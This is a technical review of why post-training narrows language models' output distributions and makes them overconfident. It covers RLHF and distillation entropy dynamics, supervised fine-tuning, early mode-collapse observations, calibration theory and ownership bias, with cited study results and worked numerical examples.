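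The coin in the last row comes from Arabi and colleagues, who asked for heads 0.5% of the time and got it 67.8% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found rates in the same range in base models whose answers didn't follow the stated bias, so the tendency may come from pretraining and have survived chat tuning. Sharpening can't explain it, since sharpening the requested distribution would make heads even rarer.

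With more than two options, models can fail both by over-selecting the option that should be most common and by replacing it with another. Yang and Zhang asked models to output "0" 50% of the time, "1" 40% and "2" 10%. Depending on the model, the share of "0" ranged from 0% to 100%.

Always answering "1" gives a distance of 0.60, and always answering "0" gives 0.50. A study of head bias needs to report the favourite's share as well as the distance, because these two different failures have similar distances.

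## Which parts of post-training concentrate probability on likely tokens?

Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning can both narrow a model's output, because they score replies one at a time and don't reward variety. Distillation, in which one model learns from another, can do the same if it uses a certain loss function. Supervised fine-tuning can widen or narrow the output, because it moves the model towards the variety of its training data. OLMo-2 became worse at sampling from stated distributions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning alike. A narrower output isn't always head-biased, however.

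### How a reward becomes an exponent

The formula from which Tan and colleagues derived their trade-off between reward and probability is the solution to the usual RLHF objective. That objective is the average reward minus a constant b times the KL divergence of the new model from a reference model, which is the model before this stage. If π(y) is the new model's probability for a whole reply y, p(y) is the reference's probability and r(y) is the reward, training maximises:

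sum over y of π(y) × [ r(y) − b × log(π(y) / p(y)) ]

To find the best π, define another distribution q, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / b) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = b × [log q(y) − log p(y) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective cancels log p(y) and leaves:

b × log Z − b × (KL divergence of π from q)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the optimum. DPO is designed to reach q too.

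Nothing in this formula favours likely replies unless the reward does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that it does, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They split the reward into the reply's real quality u(y) and a bonus for typicality, a × log p(y). Since exp((a/b) × log p(y)) is p(y) raised to the power a/b, the optimum becomes:

optimal probability ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(u(y) / b)

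Any positive a makes the exponent greater than 1, and a weaker KL penalty makes it larger. When a = b, the exponent is 2 and the optimum squares the reference probabilities. Suppose the reference model knows four jokes:

| Joke | Reference | Equal quality, a = b | D better by 3b, a = 0 | D better by 3b, a = b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53.3% | 13.8% | 32.6% |
| B | 30% | 30.0% | 10.3% | 18.3% |
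| C | 20% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| D | 10% | 3.3% | 69.1% | 40.9% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

When the jokes are equally good, typicality decides between them, and the result is simply a sharper version of the reference distribution. When D is better and raters have no typicality bias, the distribution narrows even more, but around the joke that was least likely under the reference model. Adding the bias to that case makes the distribution more even again, because the bias favors the more typical jokes while quality favors D. Typicality bias therefore explains a preference for the head, but entropy can fall without it, and the bias sometimes makes that fall smaller.

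The exponent applies to the probabilities of whole replies, and those of individual tokens can change differently. Suppose one reply begins with "The" and has a probability of 40%, while six others begin with "My" and have a probability of 10% each. Squaring the reply probabilities gives 0.16 for the first reply and 0.06 for the other six together, so the share of "The" rises from 40% to 73%. Squaring the probabilities of the two opening words instead would lower it to 31%. A model that follows the power law exactly can therefore raise the probability of a token that its base model ranked second.

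### How strongly raters prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated *a* from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and computed each reply's average log-probability per token under a large base model. They then used logistic regression to predict which reply had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference between the two averages.

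The estimate of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Increasing the difference by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42 and 1.47, respectively. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly smaller estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Five smaller base models also gave the preferred reply the higher probability in four other preference datasets, 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparisons didn't hold correctness constant, and a better reply may simply be more probable. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset, so that result doesn't measure human taste.

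Even in HelpSteer, equally correct replies can differ in quality. A clearer or better organised reply could be both more helpful and more probable, and the regression would then misattribute the effect of clarity to typicality.

The estimates of a also have to be rescaled before they are used in the exponent, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an a of 0.0057. With b = 0.1, this reduces the exponent from 6.7 to 1.06. The data support a positive a but don't show that it is large enough to cause the concentration in real chat models.

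The remedy in the paper's title is a prompt that asks for several replies with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. Software can then sample from that list. The method uses the difference that Jang and colleagues found between describing a distribution and sampling from it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as writing produced by a direct request. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus.

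Verbalized Sampling may help more because it asks for a list of answers than because it asks for their probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all the answers did better than the original Verbalized Sampling prompt on simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with Verbalized Sampling, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 92.4% and 89.3%. The success of this kind of prompting is weak evidence about what causes collapse, since it should work on a collapsed model whatever the cause.

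### Reinforcement learning without a typicality bias

Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning favors less varied output. The average reward is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring reply, and mixing in even a slightly lower-scoring one reduces it. The reward model scores each reply separately, so repeating the same joke across replies doesn't lower its score.

A KL penalty limits this concentration, but the penalty for losing variety in short answers is small. A model that always gives the same answer y has a divergence of −log p(y) from the reference model. If the reference model picks 7 as its random number 15% of the time, always picking 7 incurs a penalty of 1.9 × b, where b is the penalty coefficient. With b = 0.1, an average reward gain of 0.19 would offset this penalty.

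In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) studied how the narrowing happens during training. A training step that makes a token more likely in one context also changes predictions in others. Part of this effect depends on feature vectors, the lists of numbers that summarise each context and that the network uses to compute token scores. In the open-weight model Pythia-2.8B, the feature vectors of different samples pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 and a minimum of 0.25. Tomihari proved that if feature vectors never point in opposing directions, this part of the update boosts the rewarded token more than any other token in every context. Because the model samples likely tokens most often, rewarding its samples tends to make those tokens even more likely.

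However, rewarding every sample equally would have no effect on average. Suppose a model gives A 80% and B 20%. If both get the same reward, sampling A widens the gap between their scores by 0.4 times the step size, and sampling B narrows it by 1.6 times the step size. A comes up four times as often, so the changes cancel on average. The gap grows on average only if A gets a higher reward than B.

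Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, derived the effect of a single small update on entropy. Their formula is for distillation, but the update has the same form in reinforcement learning:

change in entropy ≈ step size × A_y × D_y

D_y = sum over tokens i of p_i² × (log p_i + H) − p_y × (log p_y + H)

Here y is the sampled token and H is the entropy before the update. The advantage, A_y, is positive if the update makes y more likely and negative if it makes y less likely. In the 80/20 example, D is −0.09 for the favourite, A, and +0.35 for the alternative, B, so rewarding A lowers entropy and rewarding B raises it. Penalising either has the opposite effect. If a model is already fairly good at a task, its likely tokens will usually earn the higher rewards, and entropy will fall.

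Tomihari's experiment fits this account. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO after supervised fine-tuning, using rewards from another model, and first-token entropy fell with every pass through the training data. When the data was split by reward, the average first-token entropy after one pass was 1.52 nats for the high-reward half and 2.44 for the low-reward half. Tomihari concludes that high-reward samples drive the fall in entropy. That follows only if the two halves started with similar entropy, and they may not have, because a prompt with an obvious opening could also be easier to answer well.

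Part of the gain in reward came from concentrating probability. When Tomihari drew several replies to each prompt and kept the best one, the GRPO model's advantage over the starting model shrank as the number of replies grew. The starting model could already produce many of the good replies, but less often.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a reply and a teacher model scores every token. A token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so training reinforces tokens that are more probable under the teacher than under the student. One might expect this to make the student about as varied as its teacher.

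Yang, Dai and colleagues found that the student's token distribution became narrower after distillation. Their teachers were Qwen3 models trained further with GRPO, and the students were the same models without that training. When each model wrote its own solutions to competition maths problems, about 74% of the distilled student's tokens fell in the lowest-entropy bin (0 to 0.1 nats), compared with about 57% of the teacher's. GRPO may already have narrowed the teacher's distribution, so 57% isn't a base-model figure. The histogram also omits the student before distillation, so it doesn't show how much of the 74% was due to distillation.

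The narrowing showed up in accuracy over repeated attempts. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 51.8% of one set of problems on a single attempt, close to the teacher's 53.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, the student solved 65.7% and the teacher 73.3%.

Most of the lost entropy came from tokens on which student and teacher already nearly agreed, because updates there were very numerous, though each removed very little. When the researchers weakened the entropy-reducing updates, most strongly where the two models agreed, the share of tokens in the lowest-entropy bin was about 55%. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports the same loss among high-entropy tokens. Only 6.8% of its student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's.

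How much training concentrates probability on likely tokens depends more on the loss function than on whether the model trains on its own text. On-policy distillation normally minimises the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student for using tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. A student that can't copy its teacher exactly therefore tends to drop some of the teacher's options. Forward KL penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that the teacher uses, so such a student tends to spread its probability too widely.

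Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, distilled chat-tuned Qwen3 models into a small base model, using forward or reverse KL on text written by either the teacher or the student. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the text. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the loss. If the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information about the task, reductions in entropy can compound, and in their runs reverse KL made entropy collapse.

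### Supervised fine-tuning follows its data

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average surprisal of the training text, which is a form of forward KL. Zucchet and Linderman proved that if a model is trained until its loss stops improving, its average entropy on the training data equals its loss.

Once training has reached a minimum, raising all of the model's probabilities to a power slightly above or below 1 can't lower the loss. The best-fitting exponent is therefore 1, where average surprisal equals entropy. This means that a fully trained model is neither too sharp nor too flat overall on its training data.

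The identity held closely for OLMo 2 models on the pretraining data after pretraining, and on the fine-tuning data after fine-tuning. Entropy still fell during fine-tuning because the fine-tuning data were more predictable. After fine-tuning, the identity no longer held on the pretraining data, so a model's entropy can be right on assistant text but wrong on other text.

Real fine-tuning often stops early or uses little data. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) studied how this affects the variety of a model's answers. They measured collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match, and divided the model's value by the target population's. If people split 60/40 on a question, the chance that two random people agree is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that splits 80/20 has a collision probability of 0.68 and a ratio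 of 1.31, so it is too concentrated. An even split gives 0.50 and a ratio of 0.96, which is slightly too diverse.

For a given context, the expected ratio over many training runs is:

expected ratio = 1 + [ variance + squared bias + 2 × (target · bias) ] / target's collision probability

The variance is how much the fitted probabilities differ between runs, and the bias is the average error of each token's probability. These two terms either raise the ratio or leave it unchanged. The last term multiplies each token's bias by its target probability and sums the products. It is negative when training gives the target's common tokens too little probability, and it can outweigh the other two. Small transformers trained on artificial languages with known probabilities erred in both directions, depending on the amount of data.

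The researchers then fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was closer to 1. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make the ratio worse, as it did for one model that started near 1 and rose to 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar the programs were in structure. Two models started out too diverse and two too concentrated, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

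These results show that supervised instruction tuning doesn't have to collapse a model's distribution, but they don't show that ordinary chat tuning is harmless. All four models had already had chat training, which may be why three of them put so much probability on a few survey answers. The new data also contained many people's different answers to the same question, whereas a chat dataset may have only one polished reply per prompt, often in the same style throughout. A model that learns such data faithfully will produce a narrow range of replies.

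The post-training stage that reduces diversity the most seems to vary. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in which some model families lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. They also cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following.

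### The early "mode collapse" observations

The confusion about which stage is responsible goes back to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), one of the first detailed descriptions of the problem, by a researcher known as janus. It compared two closed OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002, through an interface that displayed the probabilities of the top tokens.

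When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When janus changed a sentence in the middle, the reply adapted to the change and then usually returned to almost the same ending. For a random integer from 0 to 100, davinci's distribution was fairly even with a small peak at 42, while text-davinci-002's had a large peak at 97. text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to the base model's. A prompt that imitated a Python session gave a much flatter distribution, and question-and-answer formats were especially likely to produce a concentrated one. Yun and colleagues later measured a similar effect with chat templates.

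Janus also tested whether the change was just a lower effective temperature. If training had only raised the base model's token probabilities to some power, setting the temperature to that power would bring the base model back. It didn't. A temperature of 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. An invented distribution shows how this can happen:

| Tokens | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 | Temperature 1.9 |
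|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 99% | 90.7% | 38.6% |
| Ten sensible alternatives, in total | 0.99% | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| 50,000 nonsensical tokens, in total | 0.01% | 2.8% | 51.2% |

Nonsensical tokens dominate before sensible alternatives become common. This is evidence against a single exponent for every token, but it doesn't rule out the power law for whole replies, which can change the probability ranking of tokens as well as the sharpness of the distribution.

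Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the collapse in text-davinci-002 to RLHF, including in its title. Janus then learned that OpenAI had instead trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, and added a correction at the start of the post that leaves the observations unchanged. Some of those samples may have come from RLHF models, in which case fine-tuning could have copied a collapse that reinforcement learning had caused.

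A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, examined text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. The fixation on 97 was gone, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across several prompts. The follow-up suggests that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy near that of its base, while ordinary fine-tuning lacks this penalty. But the penalty still allows a model to move away from its base, and always picking 7 in the earlier example incurred little penalty. According to a summary by Skobelev and colleagues, a 2026 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues likewise found that common rewards and penalty settings can have optima that concentrate probability on few outputs.

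Readers of the follow-up objected that davinci wasn't the base of either tuned model, and the post then switched its main comparison to code-davinci-002, the base model for both. Readers also objected that next-token entropy can miss repetition in content. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a model trained to write positive text steered story after story to a wedding party, and it could have done so in many different words. Neither post can show which stage causes collapse, because the two tuned models differed in undisclosed ways.

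### Confident wording and expert text

Chat models might sound confident because reward models favour confident wording, an explanation that doesn't involve sharpening. Zhang, Yu and colleagues note that reward models can favour a particular length or style, and a confident tone could be one such style. Suppose the reference model hedges 73% of the time and answers flatly 27% of the time, and a flat answer earns a bonus of 2b. Under the formula for the optimum, the bonus multiplies the odds of a flat answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, which reverses the percentages. The model now sounds much more confident, but its entropy is unchanged. Measures of head bias would show a shift towards the tail, because the model now favours the wording that the reference model used less often.

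The essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* offers another explanation, based on how models use the text they have already written. During pretraining, every document comes from outside the model and can contain facts it doesn't know. If a physics professor writes that a certain method is the state of the art, the rest of the document will probably treat this as true, so a good predictor learns to rely on it. When the model generates its own text, it still relies on earlier statements in this way, even though any that go beyond what it knows are now its own inventions.

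According to the essay, chat tuning makes this worse because it trains the model to write as an ideal expert would. Experts rarely contradict themselves a paragraph later, so the model sticks to its first answer and builds on it. Training the model to admit ignorance is also harder than training it to be right, because the annotator has to know what the model knows, not just what is true.

The essay reports no experiments. G. and Lindsey's finding that chat-tuned models have their lowest entropy on their own replies is consistent with its argument, but a model can recognise its own style without treating its claims as expert testimony. The argument also can't explain concentration at the first token of a reply, or in a one-word answer such as a random number, because the model hasn't yet written anything to rely on. It better explains why a model sticks to a wrong answer than why it samples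 likely tokens too often.

Further training can evidently weaken the habit. A reader of the essay pointed to a published example in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 began to state a fact it hadn't yet worked out, stopped, and then derived it. The essay's prediction of stubbornness applies only where post-training gives no clear signal against it.

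## Are chat-tuned models more overconfident in their answers, and why would sharpening cause it?

Chat-tuned models usually put more probability on their answers than their accuracy justifies. Base models are usually close to calibrated, at least when they answer without reasoning first. Pretraining favours calibration because an overconfident model predicts its training text less well than it could. If post-training sharpens a calibrated distribution, confidence rises faster than accuracy. But sharpening doesn't explain all the overconfidence researchers have measured, and the results depend heavily on which confidence score they used.

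### Why pretraining favours calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive this from the training loss. Let A be the set of all texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. The model gives the whole set a probability of m(A), while the set's true share of the training distribution is d(A). Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. The cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprisal of the training data, becomes:

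loss(s) = loss(1) − d(A) × log s + log[ s × m(A) + 1 − m(A) ]

The second term reflects the higher probability of the texts in A, and the third comes from the rescaling. Differentiating gives:

slope at s = 1: m(A) − d(A)

Suppose the model puts 80% of its probability on A, but only 70% of the data is A. The slope is 0.10, so lowering s reduces the loss. The best value of s is 0.58, which lowers the model's probability for A to exactly 70% and reduces the loss by 0.028 nats. If the network can represent this simple rescaling, training should find it, and the gap should end up close to zero.

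This gap is a head excess, with the training data as the reference. The head here is made up of whole texts instead of tokens, and a text belongs to it if the model gives it a probability above the threshold. We can measure the gap without an answer key by counting how many real texts and how many of the model's samples exceed that threshold.

The gap is a weaker test than ECE because it uses a single threshold. A model that gives every possible text the same probability has a gap of zero, even though it predicts text no better than chance.

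Kalai and colleagues prove that even a calibrated base model has to make some errors. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors but have a very large calibration gap. So a large gap isn't always overconfidence, and some departures from calibration are desirable.

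### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far has been about the probabilities of particular texts. Nakkiran and colleagues extend calibration to meanings with a collapsing function, which maps every wording of an answer to one short standard form. For example, every way of saying that the capital of France is Paris becomes "Paris". The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of all wordings of its most common answer, and the model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often that answer is right.

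Their central theorem generalises the rescaling argument. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, lowering the probability of every reply in the top class on those questions would reduce its loss. The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, at any confidence level, could lower its loss.

The difficulty is that a language model can only adjust one token at a time. To multiply the probability of every "Paris" reply by s, it must change the probability of each possible next token v as follows:

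new probability of v ∝ old probability of v × [ s × g(v) + 1 − g(v) ]

Here g(v) is the chance that the reply will mean "Paris" if it continues with v. With s = 0.5, the probability of opening with "Paris" (g = 1) is multiplied by 0.5, and that of "Rome" (g = 0) by 1. If "It's" leads to Paris 80% of the time (g = 0.8), its probability is multiplied by 0.6. The model can make this adjustment only if it can predict which answer each opening will lead to.

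To be semantically calibrated, a model must be able to predict how its own answers will be distributed before it writes anything. It need not know which answer is right. This condition should hold for a question about the capital of France but not for a maths problem that the model solves in steps, since it usually can't predict the result before doing the work. Nakkiran and colleagues proved the link between calibration and loss, and showed that a small circuit can compute the adjustment from the predictions. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn.

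They tested the condition on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and answer style, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to school maths problems directly from the question. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was well calibrated.

### What sharpening does to a calibrated model

Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to three answers on each of many questions. Sharpening these probabilities by squaring and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The top answer is still right 60% of the time, but the model's confidence in it is 18 percentage points too high.

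A sampled answer behaves a little differently, because the model doesn't always pick the top option. Before sharpening, a sampled answer is right with a probability of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and its average confidence is the same. After sharpening, accuracy is 0.78 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.53. Average confidence is 0.78² + 0.20² + 0.02², or about 0.65. The next table extends this to higher powers:

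| Power | Probabilities | Accuracy of sampled answer | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.78 / 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.94 / 0.06 / 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 1.61 |
| Unlimited | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Infinite |

Accuracy and overconfidence grow together, but accuracy can't exceed 0.60, while confidence can reach 1. The training objective matters because log loss is lowest for the calibrated model in the table's first row, while a reward for correct answers is highest in the last row, where the model always gives its best guess and is completely certain of it.

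Sharpening does the most harm where the model is moderately sure. With two possible answers, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one turns a confidence of 55% into 60%, 75% into 90%, and 98% into almost 100%. A model that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated. If its top answer has a probability of 60% but is right 90% of the time, squaring moves the probability closer to the accuracy.

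The example applies the power to whole answers. When head bias sharpens individual wordings instead, it can reduce confidence in the answer that was originally most likely. Suppose answer A has three wordings with a probability of 20% each, and answer B has one wording with 40%. Squaring these four probabilities and rescaling lowers A from 60% to 43%.

### Base models and their tuned versions

The best-known evidence is a pair of GPT-4 plots that OpenAI published in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. They compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test because OpenAI didn't release the pretrained model, and plots of one model don't show which part of its post-training made calibration worse.

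Nakkiran and colleagues provide much broader evidence, from more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 replies per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

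Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Mistral-7B and a version of it with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This fits a prediction that Nakkiran and colleagues drew from their theory, which gives a reason to expect calibration after training that minimises cross-entropy, such as pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, but none after DPO or reinforcement learning. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, they blamed poor calibration on instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, while in the later conference abstract they blamed "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral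 results fit the earlier, narrower claim better, if DPO counts as reinforcement learning.

The chat template could also cause part of the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects in six pairs of open-weight models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). They used MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and measured confidence in several ways. The next table averages their ECE figures over the six pairs:

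| Confidence score | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about the option | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Instruction tuning accounts for most of the increase in every row, and the template adds a little. The base models were well calibrated mostly in the first two rows. They were already far off when asked for a percentage, so post-training can't be the only cause of poor stated confidence.

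The ECE in the first row covers all four options of each question. Their probabilities sum to roughly 1 and exactly one option is right, so average confidence and average accuracy are both about 25%. This ECE can therefore show that probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough, but not that they are too high overall. In the sharpened example above, the top answer's probability is 18 points too high, and the other two are 10 and 8 points too low.

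Separate ratings of each option aren't forced to add up to 100%, and they do show overconfidence. When the researchers asked each tuned model how confident it was in each option in turn, as if it had given that answer, its four ratings added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method.

Accuracy also rose, from 68.1% for the base models to 71.8% after tuning and 72.9% with the template. These figures count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Sharpening can't change which option has the highest probability, so it can't explain this gain. Instruction tuning must also have changed the ranking of the options.

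### Ownership bias

The same study found that the layout of the conversation was a source of overconfidence. The researchers gave the model a question, put the same possible answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer in the assistant's turn was often one the model wouldn't have chosen itself.

On MMLU, putting the answer in the assistant's turn raised confidence by an average of 15.8 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 when stated as a percentage and 26.8 when stated as a phrase. This effect, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias, ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages to 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B with phrases.

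The bias also appeared on other kinds of questions:

| Questions | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | +15.8 | +18.1 | +26.8 |
| MMLU, without options | +7.5 | +16.5 | +19.6 |
| GSM8K, school maths | +19.5 | +10.1 | +13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | +9.4 | +8.0 | +10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | +7.6 | +11.2 | +22.2 |

The last row comes from a closed OpenAI model, so the bias is not limited to open weights.

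Sharpening doesn't explain this pattern well. Some wrong answers received a confidence close to 0 when they were in the user's turn but up to 60% when they were in the assistant's. Sharpening would raise the probabilities of "true" and "false" to a power, which would push a value near 0 even lower. The effect looks more like a general shift towards endorsing whatever is in the assistant's turn. It resembles G. and Lindsey's finding that a chat-tuned model has lower entropy on text in that turn, but the two studies measured different things.

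Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This lowers ECE without retraining, by an average of 0.26 on MMLU when the model states its confidence in phrases. It changes only the confidence rating, so the model would still sample the same answers.

Instruction-tuned models may still have the information they need to state their confidence more accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in the activations of base models that tracks confidence. In all three model families tested, shifting the instruction-tuned versions' activations along this direction changed the confidence they stated. This suggests that tuned models keep an internal confidence signal that their stated percentages don't reflect faithfully, but it doesn't prove that they normally use that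 signal.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does, so it should favour calibration on its training data. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares it with GRPO and DPO by training a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method on the same data. The data covered seven tasks and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct.

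For the four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. For the other three, the model wrote an answer and then judged it, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The last column of the table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

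| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

None of the three methods raised ECE. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so this experiment shows how well each method repairs poor calibration, not how much it would harm a base model's calibration.

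Xie and colleagues attribute the modest improvement in calibration under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, with confidence as sharp as before. GRPO's average results fit this account, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. But on one set of trivia questions, GRPO lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy stayed at about 54%, and DPO lowered it to 0.172 even though accuracy fell slightly. Higher accuracy can't explain these drops, so the confidence scores must have changed too.

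The way confidence varied with accuracy is better evidence of sharpening. In the starting model, confidence was close to 0 for answers that were rarely right and jumped to almost 1 above a certain accuracy. Sharpening a calibrated yes-or-no judgement would produce such a jump at 50% accuracy. For example, raising the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to the fifth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns a 40% chance of being right into 12% confidence, and a 60% chance into 88%. After GRPO or DPO, the jump on the trivia questions was close to 50% accuracy, which may explain the lower ECE there.

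Xie and colleagues also used the confidence scores to decide when to look up information. The starting model's confidence was below 0.1 on 25.0% of the trivia questions and below 0.9 on 30.6%, so only 5.6% of its scores were between 0.1 and 0.9. After supervised fine-tuning, about 82% of the scores were in that range.

AUROC provides another check on the sharpening explanation, because sharpening a yes-or-no judgement preserves the order of the scores and so should leave the AUROC unchanged. GRPO fits this pattern on average, but DPO doesn't, particularly on maths problems, where the AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

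Ordinary chat training may not have this benefit. The model here learned from labelled examples of the same tasks, including whether its own answers were right, whereas a typical chat dataset has few examples of a model correctly doubting itself.

### Confidence after reasoning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, made a similar comparison using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 500 examples each of common-sense question answering and content moderation, then tested them on these tasks and on two related datasets. They measured confidence as the probability of the final decision token, such as "B" or "Safe".

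Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the starting models had an accuracy of 80.1% and an ECE of 0.18. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83.2% and 0.06, and GRPO 86.0% and 0.13. GRPO thus gave the highest accuracy and supervised fine-tuning the best calibration. (The paper calls the starting models "base" models, but this seems to mean only that they came before the new training.)

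The starting and GRPO models reasoned before deciding, while the supervised models gave their decision immediately. This difference matters because a decision token that follows reasoning may just repeat the conclusion of that reasoning. To test this, the researchers sampled 64 replies per question from the starting models. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right.

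They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases and again gave it a probability close to 1. The decision token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and hardly reflects whether the reasoning is correct.

This kind of overconfidence can occur without a sharpened distribution over answers. Suppose the model reasons its way to A in six of ten replies and to B in the other four, each time with a decision-token probability of 0.99. Its agreement confidence in A is only 0.6. The model would appear almost certain in a study that uses the decision token, but could appear well calibrated in one that samples many replies.

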